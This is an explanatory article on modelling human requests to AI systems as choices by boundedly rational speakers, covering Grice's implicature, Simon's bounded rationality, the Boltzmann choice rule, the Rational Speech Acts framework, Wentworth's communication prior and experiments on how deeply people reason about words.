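# Modelling human messages as choices made by a boundedly rational person

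## What does it mean to treat a message as a choice?

A person who wants something from an AI system can nearly always word the request in more than one way. Someone who needs a room for the night can ask for a cheap hotel, a decent hotel, a hotel near the station, or just "a hotel". Treating the message as a choice means interpreting it in light of those alternatives. The system assumes that the person had a goal and picked these words as a reasonable way of reaching it, then infers the goal from the words. To do this, it needs a speaker model, which describes how likely a person with a given goal is to send each possible message. This model is the hardest part to get right, because people write in a hurry, know only part of what matters and sometimes word things badly.

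The approach combines a theory of conversation from philosophy, a theory of limited decision-makers from economics, and a formula for noisy choice that psychologists and economists both use. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, adopted it because nobody can write instructions complete enough to follow literally.

### Command, statement or evidence

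Suppose a person tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." The example comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a paper on how robots can learn what people want from many kinds of behaviour. If the robot takes the sentence as a literal command, anything it does out of the water counts as obeying, including standing still.

The robot could instead take the sentence as a true-or-false statement that the person wants it to stay out of the water. If the robot accepts this, it can rule out every goal that would make the statement false. This improves on simply obeying, since the conclusion still holds in later tasks. But the robot can't rule out that the person wants it to do nothing at all, because doing nothing would also keep it out of the water.

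Once the robot treats the sentence as evidence of a choice, it can infer that the person probably didn't want it to stay idle. A person who wanted no movement could have said something easier, such as "stay there". People constantly interpret one another this way. If someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer gets up and closes it, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry points out, the words are conventionally a question that "Yes" would answer.

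A literal listener interprets a message using only the conventional meaning of its words. A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose that message over the others available, and uses the answer to update their beliefs.

### Bayes' rule applied to a message

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal | message) ∝ P(message | goal) × P(goal)

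The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability the system gave to the goal before the message arrived. P(message | goal) is the speaker model. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of the goal given the message.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "find me a cheap hotel". The user wants either the lowest price or good value, meaning a pleasant room that is worth its price, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Users who want the lowest price would send this message with probability 0.6, and users who want good value would send it with probability 0.3. Multiplying each of these by 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.15, so the posterior probability that the user wants the lowest price is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67.

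Now suppose the user is typing while running for a train. Somebody who wants good value has no time to describe a pleasant room, so they fall back on "cheap" more often, with probability 0.4. Somebody who wants the lowest price sometimes manages only "hotel", so their probability of writing "cheap" drops to 0.5. The products become 0.25 for lowest price and 0.20 for good value, and the posterior for lowest price falls to about 0.56. The assistant interprets the same words differently only because its model of the person has changed.

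For the two speaker probabilities, only the ratio matters. Values of 0.06 and 0.03 would also give 0.67, which is convenient because any exact sentence is improbable. The result also depends on the prior. If past bookings had led the assistant to put 0.8 on good value, the probability of lowest price after the unhurried message would be one in three. A literal listener who thinks "cheap" fits both goals equally well would learn nothing from the message and stay at the original 0.5.

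The speaker model also depends on a list of alternatives, which the system usually has to guess. Suppose a booking app has two buttons, "cheap" and "luxury". Users who want the lowest price and users who want good value both press "cheap" almost every time, so the system learns little from the press about which of the two a user wants. It learns far more when a user types "cheap" into an empty box, because the user could have typed "good value" instead. Jeon and colleagues call such an unseen list an implicit choice set. They warn that a system may get it wrong and then draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

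### Why hearers infer more than the words contain

The philosopher H. P. Grice described this kind of inference decades before anyone modelled it quantitatively. In his 1967 Harvard lectures, published in part as *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), he proposed that people in conversation expect one another to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the shared purpose of the talk calls for at that point. Under its maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly.

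Because hearers expect speakers to cooperate, they can recover more than the speaker literally said. In Grice's example, a man asks his friend B how a mutual acquaintance is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison literally means only that the acquaintance hasn't been there, but B implies something else, perhaps that the acquaintance is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice called this implied content an implicature. The hearer infers it by looking for a reason why a cooperative speaker would mention prison at all.

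The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives a plainer case in which the inference depends on what the speaker could have said instead. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, since a speaker who knew that all of them smoke could have said so just as briefly. But if the sentence answers the question "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it conveys that the speaker doesn't know. The inference changes with what the hearer supposes the speaker to know, much as the hotel inference changed with the user's hurry. The speaker can also cancel the usual implicature without contradiction by adding "indeed, all do", just as further evidence can overturn a conclusion that was sensible without it.

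Grice wanted to treat talking as a "special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior", and he compared it to practical work such as mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. He framed his maxims around exchanging information, but noted that the scheme would have to be broadened to cover directing what other people do. Requests to an AI system fall under that broader scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that imperatives fall outside his strict definition of implicature, although they resemble the cases inside it in many ways.

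Critics of Grice's theory object that its maxims predict implicatures that speakers don't convey, often fail to determine a single implicature, and conflict with each other. Speakers also have aims besides being informative, such as being polite, speaking with style, or misleading somebody without lying. Grice himself was unsure whether he could show that following the cooperative principle is rational and not just common. Cooperation is a safer assumption when a person is using an assistant than in conversation generally, because someone who wants a hotel gains nothing by being misunderstood. The assumption is less safe when the person is testing the system or is embarrassed about the real reason for asking.

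Grice's account also doesn't quantify how confident a hearer should be. It can explain why a hearer suspects that "cheap" means lowest price, but working out whether the probability of that meaning is 0.67 or 0.56 requires a model of how people choose.

### Choosing within limits

Economists long worked with a simple model of choice in which a person knows all the options, foresees their consequences and picks the best one. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing this person with one whose reasoning fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have. Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later as shorthand for the proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry. The term means pursuing goals sensibly with limited time, knowledge, memory and attention.

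Two of Simon's simplifications apply directly to messages. First, people choose from the options they consider, which may be a small part of the options that exist. A user who writes "cheap" without thinking of "good value" hasn't rejected "good value", and a system that assumes they have will infer too much from "cheap". Second, people often stop at an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. He described a homeowner who treats any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory, without working out the best price the market could bear. A satisficing speaker likewise sends the first phrase that seems likely to work.

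Simon did not think such shortcuts were foolish. In two chess positions he examined, sixteen moves might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but searching for clearly winning positions left fewer than 100 worth examining.

Simon (1978) acknowledged in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that a theory of bounded rationality assumes much less ability in the agent but makes prediction less simple. The environment fully determines a perfectly rational agent's behaviour, so a theorist can predict it without observing the agent. The same holds for an AI system interpreting a request. It needs to know only the possible goals and the possible messages if it assumes the person is perfectly rational, but once it assumes limits, it also needs facts about this person's limits, and one short message contains few of them.

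### The Boltzmann choice rule

The usual compromise is to squeeze all of those limits into a single number. The Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability that a person with a certain goal sends message u:

P(u | goal) = exp(β × U(u, goal)) / Σ exp(β × U(u′, goal))

The utility U(u, goal) is how well sending message u serves the goal. The sum in the denominator runs over every available message u′, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the best message. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the probability of the best message approaches one.

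The hotel example, with new figures, shows how β affects an inference. Suppose the user can send only two messages, "find me a cheap hotel" and "find me a good-value hotel". For a user who wants the lowest price, the "cheap" message has utility 1 and the "good-value" message has utility 0. For a user who wants good value, the "good-value" message has utility 1 and the "cheap" message has utility 0.5, since a cheap hotel is sometimes a nice one. The assistant again starts from even odds between the two kinds of user, then receives the "cheap" message.

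| β | P("cheap" \| lowest price) | P("cheap" \| good value) | Posterior for lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 10 | >0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The same word can leave the assistant undecided or almost certain about what the speaker meant, depending on β, which represents how carefully it assumes the speaker chose the word. If the assistant sets β too high, it will confidently misread people who were typing in a rush.

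Jeon and colleagues justify this formula by deriving it from a form of satisficing. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann rule is the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond that fact (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and a larger shortfall gives a lower β. This is only loosely related to Simon's satisficing, in which a person goes through options in some order and stops at one that is good enough, so the order matters. The derivation fixes only how good the choices are on average and doesn't model a search.

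A more serious limit of the rule is that no value of β describes a person who consistently makes the same mistake. For any β above zero, the best message remains the most probable one, which suits a person who slips now and then. But somebody who believes that "half board" means breakfast only will ask for the wrong thing every time, however carefully they choose.

### From one request to what a person values

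So far the goal has been whatever the user wanted tonight, but alignment researchers usually want a reward function, a more general rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Jeon and colleagues study a robot, and their reward function scores each complete course of behaviour the robot might follow. It doesn't score sentences directly, so they give each sentence the average score of all the behaviours consistent with it. Bayes' rule then works as before, with candidate reward functions in place of goals.

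Value learning means inferring a person's reward function or preferences from what they do and say. In the hotel case, the inferred preferences would include how much the user would pay for a quiet street or a shorter walk, and they would apply to bookings the user has not yet mentioned. This approach is attractive because people find it very hard to write down a reward function correctly, but their behaviour gives many clues to it. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to demonstrations, to comparisons between two options, and even to a person switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice to stop the robot rather than let it continue.

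The fields that contributed to this approach arrived at it separately. In the 1950s, statisticians and psychologists were using Boltzmann-type choice rules to model how people compare and rank things. In AI, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from observed behaviour. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave the idea a Bayesian form in 2007. In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people understand one another's actions as planning run in reverse, from the action back to the goal.

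Linguists came to treat messages as choices through the work of Grice. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes a probabilistic branch of pragmatics, the study of meaning in use, that keeps Grice's rational speaker but replaces his all-or-nothing inferences with degrees of probability. Michael Franke and Gerhard Jäger, who set out the programme, add that speakers are only approximately optimal because their cognitive abilities are limited. The best-known model of this kind is the Rational Speech Acts framework, and Jeon and colleagues state that their treatment of language is equivalent to it. Alignment researchers have since built on the same idea in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a robot work toward a reward that only the person knows, and in what John Wentworth calls a communication prior, the assumption that someone chose their words to be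 understood.

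## How should an AI read a message from a perfectly rational speaker?

A listener who knows that the speaker always sends the best message available can rule out every goal for which the speaker had a better one. The listener can then recover a precise meaning from words that are ambiguous when taken literally. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates this with a small game.

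Alice has one of three objects: a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle. She wants Bob to learn which one it is, but she can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both players know these rules beforehand. Bob represents the AI, Alice the person instructing it, and the object whatever she wants.

A clever Bob can identify the object from any of the three messages, even "This is not a pipe", which is true of all three objects. "Round" means the circle, the only round object. "Red" means the triangle, because Alice would have said "round" if she had the circle. "Not a pipe" means the square, because she would have chosen a better message for either of the other two. Wentworth compares this to Codenames, a party game in which a single clue has to point to several words. A player who hears the clue "blue" might think of sky and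 water, then reason that a partner who meant those would have said "weather", and settle on sky and sapphire.

### Working from the literal guess to the intended meaning

Bob begins with a literal guess, P₀, which uses only what the words mean:

P₀(object | u) ∝ [u is true of the object] × P(object)

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If the three objects are equally probable beforehand, P₀ has these values:

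| Alice's object | "Round" | "Red" | "Not a pipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Red circle | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Bob also knows that Alice chose her message to help him. He assumes she picked the one that gives her actual object the highest probability under P₀, which is the largest number in that object's row. For the triangle this is "red", for the circle "round", and for the square "not a pipe". He then updates on that assumption:

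P₁(object | u) ∝ [u is the best message for the object under P₀] × P₀(object | u)

In the "red" column, the circle's probability falls to 0 because "red" isn't the best message for it, and the triangle's rises to 1. In the "not a pipe" column, only the square remains possible.

Bob can repeat the calculation, this time assuming that Alice chose the best message under P₁. The result, P₂, is identical to P₁, so the calculation has converged after one step. In longer games, Bob keeps repeating this step, and each time he replaces the previous guess inside the bracket with the new one. The factor outside the bracket stays at P₀, because a message that is best under a later guess was also best under all the earlier ones, so multiplying by the later guess would count the same evidence twice.

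The result holds even if the objects aren't equally probable. As long as each has some chance of being Alice's, "round" is the best message for the circle and "red" is the best for the triangle. If Bob trusts Alice to choose perfectly, he is certain that "red" means the triangle, even if she has the circle eight times out of ten.

### Why the ideal has more than one solution

Alice cares about Bob's final interpretation, and his first guess matters to her only as a step on the way. Wentworth therefore also gives a shorter formula that skips the sequence of guesses:

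P(object | u) ∝ [u is the best message for the object under P] × P₀(object | u)

This is a fixed-point formula because the same P appears on both sides. A solution is a way of interpreting messages that is correct if Alice chooses her messages expecting Bob to interpret them that way. The communication prior in its ideal form is the assumption inside the bracket, that Alice picked the message that works best given Bob's final interpretation of it.

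The formula has more than one solution. P₁ satisfies it, but so does a worse interpretation in which "red" and "round" both mean the circle, and "not a pipe" gives the triangle and the square a probability of 1/2 each. If Alice has the circle, she can say "red" or "round", since either makes Bob certain. If she has the triangle, "red" would make Bob conclude that she has the circle, so her best option is "not a pipe", which gives the triangle a probability of 1/2. The same is true of the square. Bob's interpretation fits these choices exactly, but he identifies the object in only two rounds out of three on average.

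Neither player can fix this alone. If Alice starts saying "red" for the triangle, Bob still guesses the circle. If Bob starts reading "red" as the triangle, he is wrong whenever Alice uses it for the circle.

Starting from literal meaning leads Bob to the better solution. Under P₀, the circle has probability 1/2 given "red" and 1 given "round", so the first update rules out the circle as the meaning of "red". "Red" can then mean the triangle, and "not a pipe" can mean the square. Bob would reach the worse solution only if he started out believing that Alice never says "red" about the triangle, and nothing in the meaning of the words suggests that. Alice speaks the same language, so she can predict that he will start from literal meaning.

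Telling both players to adopt whichever solution lets them communicate best would work here, but not in games with several perfect solutions. *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (Franke, 2011) gives an example about permission. The rules let the hearer take only an apple, only a pear, or either one, and the speaker can say "you may take an apple", "you may take a pear" or "you may take an apple or a pear". English speakers use the long sentence when either fruit is allowed. But the two would understand each other just as well if "you may take an apple" meant that either was allowed and the long sentence meant that only the apple was. Under this odd code, the speaker still says nothing false. Both codes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

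### The Rational Speech Acts framework

Wentworth's Alice never sends her second-best message. If a real speaker did so once, saying "red" about the circle, Bob would be certain of the wrong object. The Rational Speech Acts framework avoids this by giving the speaker the Boltzmann choice rule in place of a perfect choice. The psychologists Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, published the first version, and Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set out the general form. It has three equations:

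Literal listener: L₀(object | u) ∝ [u is true of the object] × P(object)

Speaker: S₁(u | object) ∝ exp(β × (log L₀(object | u) − cost(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(object | u) ∝ S₁(u | object) × P(object)

The literal listener is the same as P₀. The speaker equation is the Boltzmann rule, with utility given by how certain the message would make a literal listener of the right object, minus the effort of sending it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never sends a message that is false of her object. The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. The literal listener exists only in Bob's model of Alice, but it gives the reasoning a starting point. Without it, Bob would be modelling Alice modelling Bob without end.

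If all messages have zero cost, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the probability of a message is proportional to L₀ raised to the power β. Take β = 1. If Alice has the triangle, the weights are 1/2 for "red" and 1/3 for "not a pipe", so she says "red" with probability 0.60. If she has the circle, she can also say "round", which has weight 1, so the probability of "red" falls to 0.27. On hearing "red", Bob gives the triangle a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27), or 0.69. At β = 4, Alice says "red" with probability 0.84 if she has the triangle and 0.06 if she has the circle, and the triangle's probability rises to 0.93.

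| Listener | P(triangle \| "red") | P(square \| "not a pipe") |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic, β just above 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pragmatic, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Pragmatic, β = 4 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Pragmatic, perfect speaker | 1 | 1 |

The second row describes a speaker who picks at random among true messages. Bob still learns more from her than a literal listener would, even though he knows only that she tells the truth. Two of the messages are true of the triangle and all three are true of the circle, so she says "red" half the time for the triangle and a third of the time for the circle.

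When the speaker is less than perfectly rational, Bob's prior beliefs matter again. Suppose Alice has the circle with probability 0.8 and each of the other two objects with probability 0.1, but the literal listener she imagines treats all three as equally probable. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes this as a common simplification. On hearing "red", Bob assigns the triangle a probability of 0.64 at β = 4 and 0.22 at β = 1, compared with 1 when the speaker is perfectly rational. At β = 1, he thinks it more likely that Alice described the common circle carelessly than that she described the rare triangle carefully.

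Frank and Goodman compared their model with the judgements of 745 people recruited online. Each person saw three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. To measure the prior, the researchers told another group only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and asked them to bet on the object. The last group also bet on the object, but heard a word they knew, such as "blue". The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the average bets about speakers and at 0.99 with the average bets of listeners. The correlation for listeners fell to 0.87 when the researchers removed predictions of 0 and 100. The predictions used β = 1 and constant message costs. Frank and Goodman show in their supplement that the speaker then uses a true word with a probability inversely proportional to the number of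 objects it fits. The close match is good evidence that people interpret words roughly this way on average, in tiny games with a fixed vocabulary. Each participant made only one judgement, so the results are weak evidence about how any one person reasons.

### More rounds of reasoning

Bob could also imagine an Alice who chooses her words for a pragmatic listener, then a listener who understands that Alice, and so on. At β = 1, the probability of the triangle given "red" goes from 0.69 to 0.77 to 0.82 over the first three rounds and keeps climbing toward 1. At β = 0.5, it starts at 0.64 and never rises much above 0.68.

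Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explain why β makes this difference. They proved that each round increases the sum of two quantities:

randomness of the speaker's choices + β × expected utility

The randomness is the entropy of the speaker's messages given her object, and the expected utility measures how well informed the listener ends up, minus any penalty for the messages. In a basic game with equally probable objects, one message per object and no message penalties, a code that communicates perfectly maximises the sum when β is at least 1, provided the meanings of the words allow such a code. When β is below 1, randomness counts for more than expected utility.

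Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that further rounds of reasoning can make communication worse, contrary to what researchers had widely assumed. In a three-message game where every message applied at least slightly to every object, expected utility fell over successive rounds at β = 0.9. An AI therefore can't make up for a careless speaker by adding more layers of "she thinks that I think".

### Iterated best response

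Nine years earlier, Franke had developed a recursion similar to Wentworth's to explain how hearers infer "not all" from "some". In his iterated best response model, a level-0 hearer takes every message literally, and a level-0 speaker picks a true message at random. A player at each higher level makes the best response to a partner one level below. Jäger and Ebert's *Pragmatic Rationalizability* proposes a similar model in which literal meaning is also the default interpretation.

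In Wentworth's game, a level-1 speaker who expects a literal hearer says "round" for the circle, "red" for the triangle and "not a pipe" for the square. A level-2 hearer interprets her messages accordingly, which gives the same result as P₁. A chain that starts from the level-0 speaker reaches this result sooner. Its level-1 hearer picks the triangle on hearing "red", because "red" is one of two true messages for the triangle but one of three for the circle. Franke proves that both chains always reach a fixed point in games with finitely many states and messages, though not necessarily the same one.

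The main difference from Rational Speech Acts is that Franke's hearer has to pick an interpretation. The level-1 hearer in the second row of the table above is only 60% confident that "red" means the triangle, but he interprets it that way outright. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds this hard to justify. In *RSA vs IBR*, he argues that a hearer in that position would be unsure what the speaker meant, and would bet on the interpretation only if the odds were good enough, rather than act as though it were true. Schwarz rebuilds two of Franke's examples with hearers who keep their probabilities, and they reach the same final code a few rounds later. The probabilities are worth keeping for an AI system, because an assistant that is 60% confident of what a user wants has a reason to ask, which it would lose by settling on an interpretation.

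Franke's chain selects the ordinary code in the apple-and-pear case, but Schwarz shows that this requires the hearer to consider "only an apple" and "only a pear" exactly equally probable. It also requires a speaker who has no message that would work to choose one at random, with no preference for a shorter sentence and no option of staying silent. Franke acknowledges that the derivation also fails with three fruits. Wentworth's game needs none of these conditions, so it makes the literal starting point look more dependable than it is in general.

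### What the ideal takes for granted

The calculations so far assume that Bob knows exactly which messages Alice could have sent. If she is using a device with no button for "round", then "red" is her best message for the circle as well as the triangle. If Bob doesn't know the button is missing, he will read every "red" as the triangle and be wrong half the time. Adding a message can cause as much error as removing one. Franke points out that if hearers counted "some but not all" among the alternatives to "some", they would no longer infer "not all" from "some". They would conclude that the speaker didn't know, since she could otherwise have said "all" or "some but not all". His model is a theory of how people reason about alternatives once they have them. He leaves open where the alternatives come from, which Goodman and Frank also list as an unsolved question.

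Alice and Bob must also agree on what the words mean. If she calls the blue square "red", as a joke or a slip of the tongue, Bob can't work out what she means at any value of β, because no speaker in his model would say it. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves that the basic pragmatic listener gives zero probability to every interpretation that contradicts the literal meaning. Goodman and Frank describe an extension that handles exaggeration by letting the listener also infer which topic the speaker cares about. If someone says their kettle cost a thousand dollars, this listener can conclude that they are complaining about the price and that the true price was much lower.

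Alice also needs to know how Bob will interpret her. In this game a mistake about that can be harmless, since an Alice who expects a literal listener sends the same messages as an Alice who expects the pragmatic listener P₁. The mistake does matter if she and Bob have different fixed points in mind. When the vocabulary is open, a speaker who doubts that the listener will draw the right inference has good reason to say more than the ideal requires, such as "red and not round". Many people who use an AI system have only a vague idea of how it interprets them, so the system shouldn't assume that they are relying on it to infer more than they say.

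The last assumption is unlimited reasoning. Wentworth's game takes one step of reasoning, but the apple-and-pear case takes several, and he concedes that Codenames players don't reliably think that far. He calls the formula an idealised communication prior for idealised agents. For alignment, he would replace the perfect Alice with a rough model of a human who thinks the message will get the meaning across. He also says the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment by itself, since the AI still needs a good enough model of the person. He hopes, though, that small errors in the model would correct themselves.

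### Why the speaker and listener need a common interest

Every inference in this section assumes that Alice wants Bob to succeed. Franke's models build this shared aim into the payoffs by giving both players 1 if the hearer interprets the message correctly and 0 if not. This is a strict version of Grice's cooperative principle. *Free choice from iterated best response* notes that these payoffs also assume all messages take the speaker equal effort.

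Now suppose Alice wins whenever Bob guesses wrong. She can say "this is not a pipe" whatever she has, and it will always be true. A literal Bob still gives each object a probability of one third, which is right because her message gives no information about which one she has. A pragmatic Bob who still thinks she is helping becomes certain that she has the square, and he is wrong in two rounds out of three. The reasoning that helped him learn more from a cooperative message now gives him unjustified confidence.

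Once Bob realises what she is doing, he has no reason to listen. *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*, an essay on signalling, illustrates this with a gazelle and a cheetah. Any gazelle, fast or slow, would like to tell the cheetah that it is too fast to be worth chasing, so the cheetah learns nothing from that message and has no incentive to understand it. When interests conflict only partly, messages can still carry some information. In economic models where the sender wants to exaggerate, fewer distinct messages remain credible as the two sides' interests move apart, until the sender says the same thing in every situation.

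Opponents can still communicate if false messages are harder or more harmful to send than true ones. A gazelle that leaps high with stiff legs gives the cheetah evidence of its fitness, because a weak or injured gazelle can't leap that high. Such signals are wasteful and can't express much. The essay adds, citing Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom, that honest signals needn't be wasteful as long as dishonest ones would harm the sender. If a community punishes liars, its members can keep using ordinary words, which take little effort. But punishment works best for claims that somebody can check, and a person's account of why they want something is hard to check. If a user expects an AI system to refuse once it knows their real purpose, the system can't treat their stated purpose as a message chosen to inform it.

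## How do people really choose their words, and how can a model allow for it?

In Wentworth's three-object game, Bob can be certain that "red" means the triangle because Alice always picks the best message. Suppose instead that with probability ε she doesn't bother and picks a true message at random, and otherwise she picks the best one.

If Alice has the triangle, two messages are true, so she says "red" with probability 1 − ε/2. If she has the circle, she says "red" only when she is being careless, and then one time in three. With equally probable objects, Bayes' rule gives:

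P(triangle | "red") = (1 − ε/2) / (1 − ε/2 + ε/3)

The last column of the table shows what this probability becomes if Alice has the circle eight times out of ten and each of the other objects once.

| ε | P(triangle \| "red") | P(square \| "not a pipe") | P(triangle \| "red"), circle common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

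At ε = 0.3, Bob can still rely on "red" when the objects are equally probable, but when circles are common, hearing it leaves him guessing no better than chance.

Real people fail to choose the best message for more specific reasons, and each reason changes the probabilities differently. The reasons below apply to people who have their facts right, since false beliefs and bad plans need different treatment.

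### How many steps ahead people think

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, recruited 60 people online to play the speaker in a game. The speaker had to point out one of three figures by sending one of four pictures: a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat. No picture showed a robot or a scarf, although some figures were robots or wore scarves. Each person made 66 choices. The researchers excluded the people with the most errors, which left 50.

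In the easy cases, the speaker might have to point out a green monster in a red hat near a robot in a red hat. "Green monster" fits one figure and "red hat" fits two, so the speaker only has to work out which message a literal listener would understand correctly. Speakers sent the better message 82% of the time.

The hard cases added a green monster in a blue hat, so that each message fitted two figures. "Green monster" is still the better choice, but only if the speaker expects the listener to reason too. Such a listener would take "red hat" to mean the robot, because the speaker has no other way to describe the robot. Speakers sent "green monster" 53% of the time and "red hat" 45%, which is hard to tell from guessing.

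To allow for such differences, Franke and Degen treat the population as a mixture of levels:

P(u | object) = π₀ S₀(u | object) + π₁ S₁(u | object) + π₂ S₂(u | object)

S₀ is the literal speaker from Franke's earlier model, while S₁ and S₂ reason one and two steps ahead. The weights π are the shares of each kind of speaker, estimated at 12% literal, 84% one-step and 4% deeper. The estimate of β was about 3.3.

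In Wentworth's game, one-step and deeper speakers send the same ideal messages, so the share of literal speakers serves as ε. If 12% of speakers are literal, Bob is 96% sure that "red" means the triangle. If the other speakers also choose with a β of 3.3 instead of perfectly, he is 87% sure. The results of the monster game may not carry over exactly, but on these figures imprecise choices by one-step speakers lower Bob's certainty more than literal speakers do.

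People reason less well about messages when they receive them than when they send them. In a companion experiment, Franke and Degen classed about 30% of listeners as literal. Another 56% reasoned as if the speaker picked a true message at random, and only 14% reasoned about a speaker who was trying to be informative. Yet a model that put everyone in that last group, with some noise, matched the average choices of speakers and listeners with a correlation of 0.997. A model can fit the average well even if few people reason the way it assumes, which is a problem for a system that has to interpret one user.

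The 0.99 correlation that Frank and Goodman reported for listeners is open to the same doubt. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out that, by their count, only about 17% of those trials had an answer that pragmatic reasoning could find. In the rest, the word either fitted one object or left an ambiguity that no reasoning could settle. They ran a new version in which 3,374 people made one choice each. In the trials that could test pragmatic reasoning, listeners split almost evenly between the two objects the word fitted. Overall, a literal listener with a measured preference for eye-catching objects predicted choices slightly better than the pragmatic model did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.87. A second experiment found some pragmatic reasoning, but only after colour words, when 64% of listeners chose the object the pragmatic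 model favours.

The speakers in the first experiment did much better, choosing the more informative word 97% of the time when it named a shape and 89% when it named a colour. Their choices also allow a rough estimate of β. In the trials where one word fitted only the target and the other fitted two objects, speakers favoured the precise word by 94 to 6 for shapes and 90 to 10 for colours. Averaging out the preference for shape words leaves odds of about 12 to 1. The Boltzmann speaker gives odds of 2 to the power β, so β is about 3.6, close to Franke and Degen's figure from a different game.

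Frank and Goodman set β to 1, which implies odds of only 2 to 1. Their model could still correlate at 0.98 with the speakers' bets, because correlation measures whether predictions and data rise and fall together, regardless of how steeply. (Bets may also be less lopsided than choices.) The steepness matters for an AI system because it determines how confident the system should be.

People reason more in longer games. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, report a later study of 254 listeners in which about 34% were literal, 26% reasoned one step and 40% reasoned at the deepest of the three levels. In their own preregistered experiment, people who kept looking longer for a solution did better at the game. They suggest that people start with an easy strategy and switch to a harder one only when the easy one keeps failing. If that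 is right, a person's level depends partly on how much effort the situation seems to deserve, and someone dashing off a request may reason less than they would in a laboratory.

Classing people by their choices can misjudge how deeply they reason. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports that some participants, when asked to explain themselves, said they were choosing the odd one out, the object that the message did *not* describe. They scored badly for a reason unrelated to their depth of reasoning.

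Adding more rounds of recursive reasoning to a model doesn't generally make it fit people better. In *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018), people played a word-association game in which a clue had to point to a pair of words, and models with no recursive reasoning best fitted both speakers and listeners. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared their models with listeners' choices from an earlier reference game and found that the fit improved over the first few rounds of reasoning, then got worse.

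The speaker results matter most for an AI system, and they support assuming that a speaker uses one step of reasoning, with a fair amount of noise. The system can also treat the number of steps as unknown and estimate it for each person. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) tries to do this for a game in which speakers describe one of three colours, inferring from each player's words how far that player reasons.

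### Words that come easily

Even a speaker who knows the best message may send one that is easier to produce. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026), Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair studied this using transcripts of spoken English conversations. They cut each sentence after its main verb and asked how else the speaker could have continued. In their example, someone who has said "My boss confirmed" might continue with "that we were absolutely crazy" or "we were wildly off the mark".

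The language model GPT-4o wrote at least ten paraphrases of each real ending. The researchers then measured how predictable each ending was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model (here the older GPT-2) gives the words in context. Across 309 sentences, the real ending had the lowest surprisal of the available wordings 53.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. It was the shortest only 28.6% of the time. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of endings, length had no effect on the choice among paraphrases.

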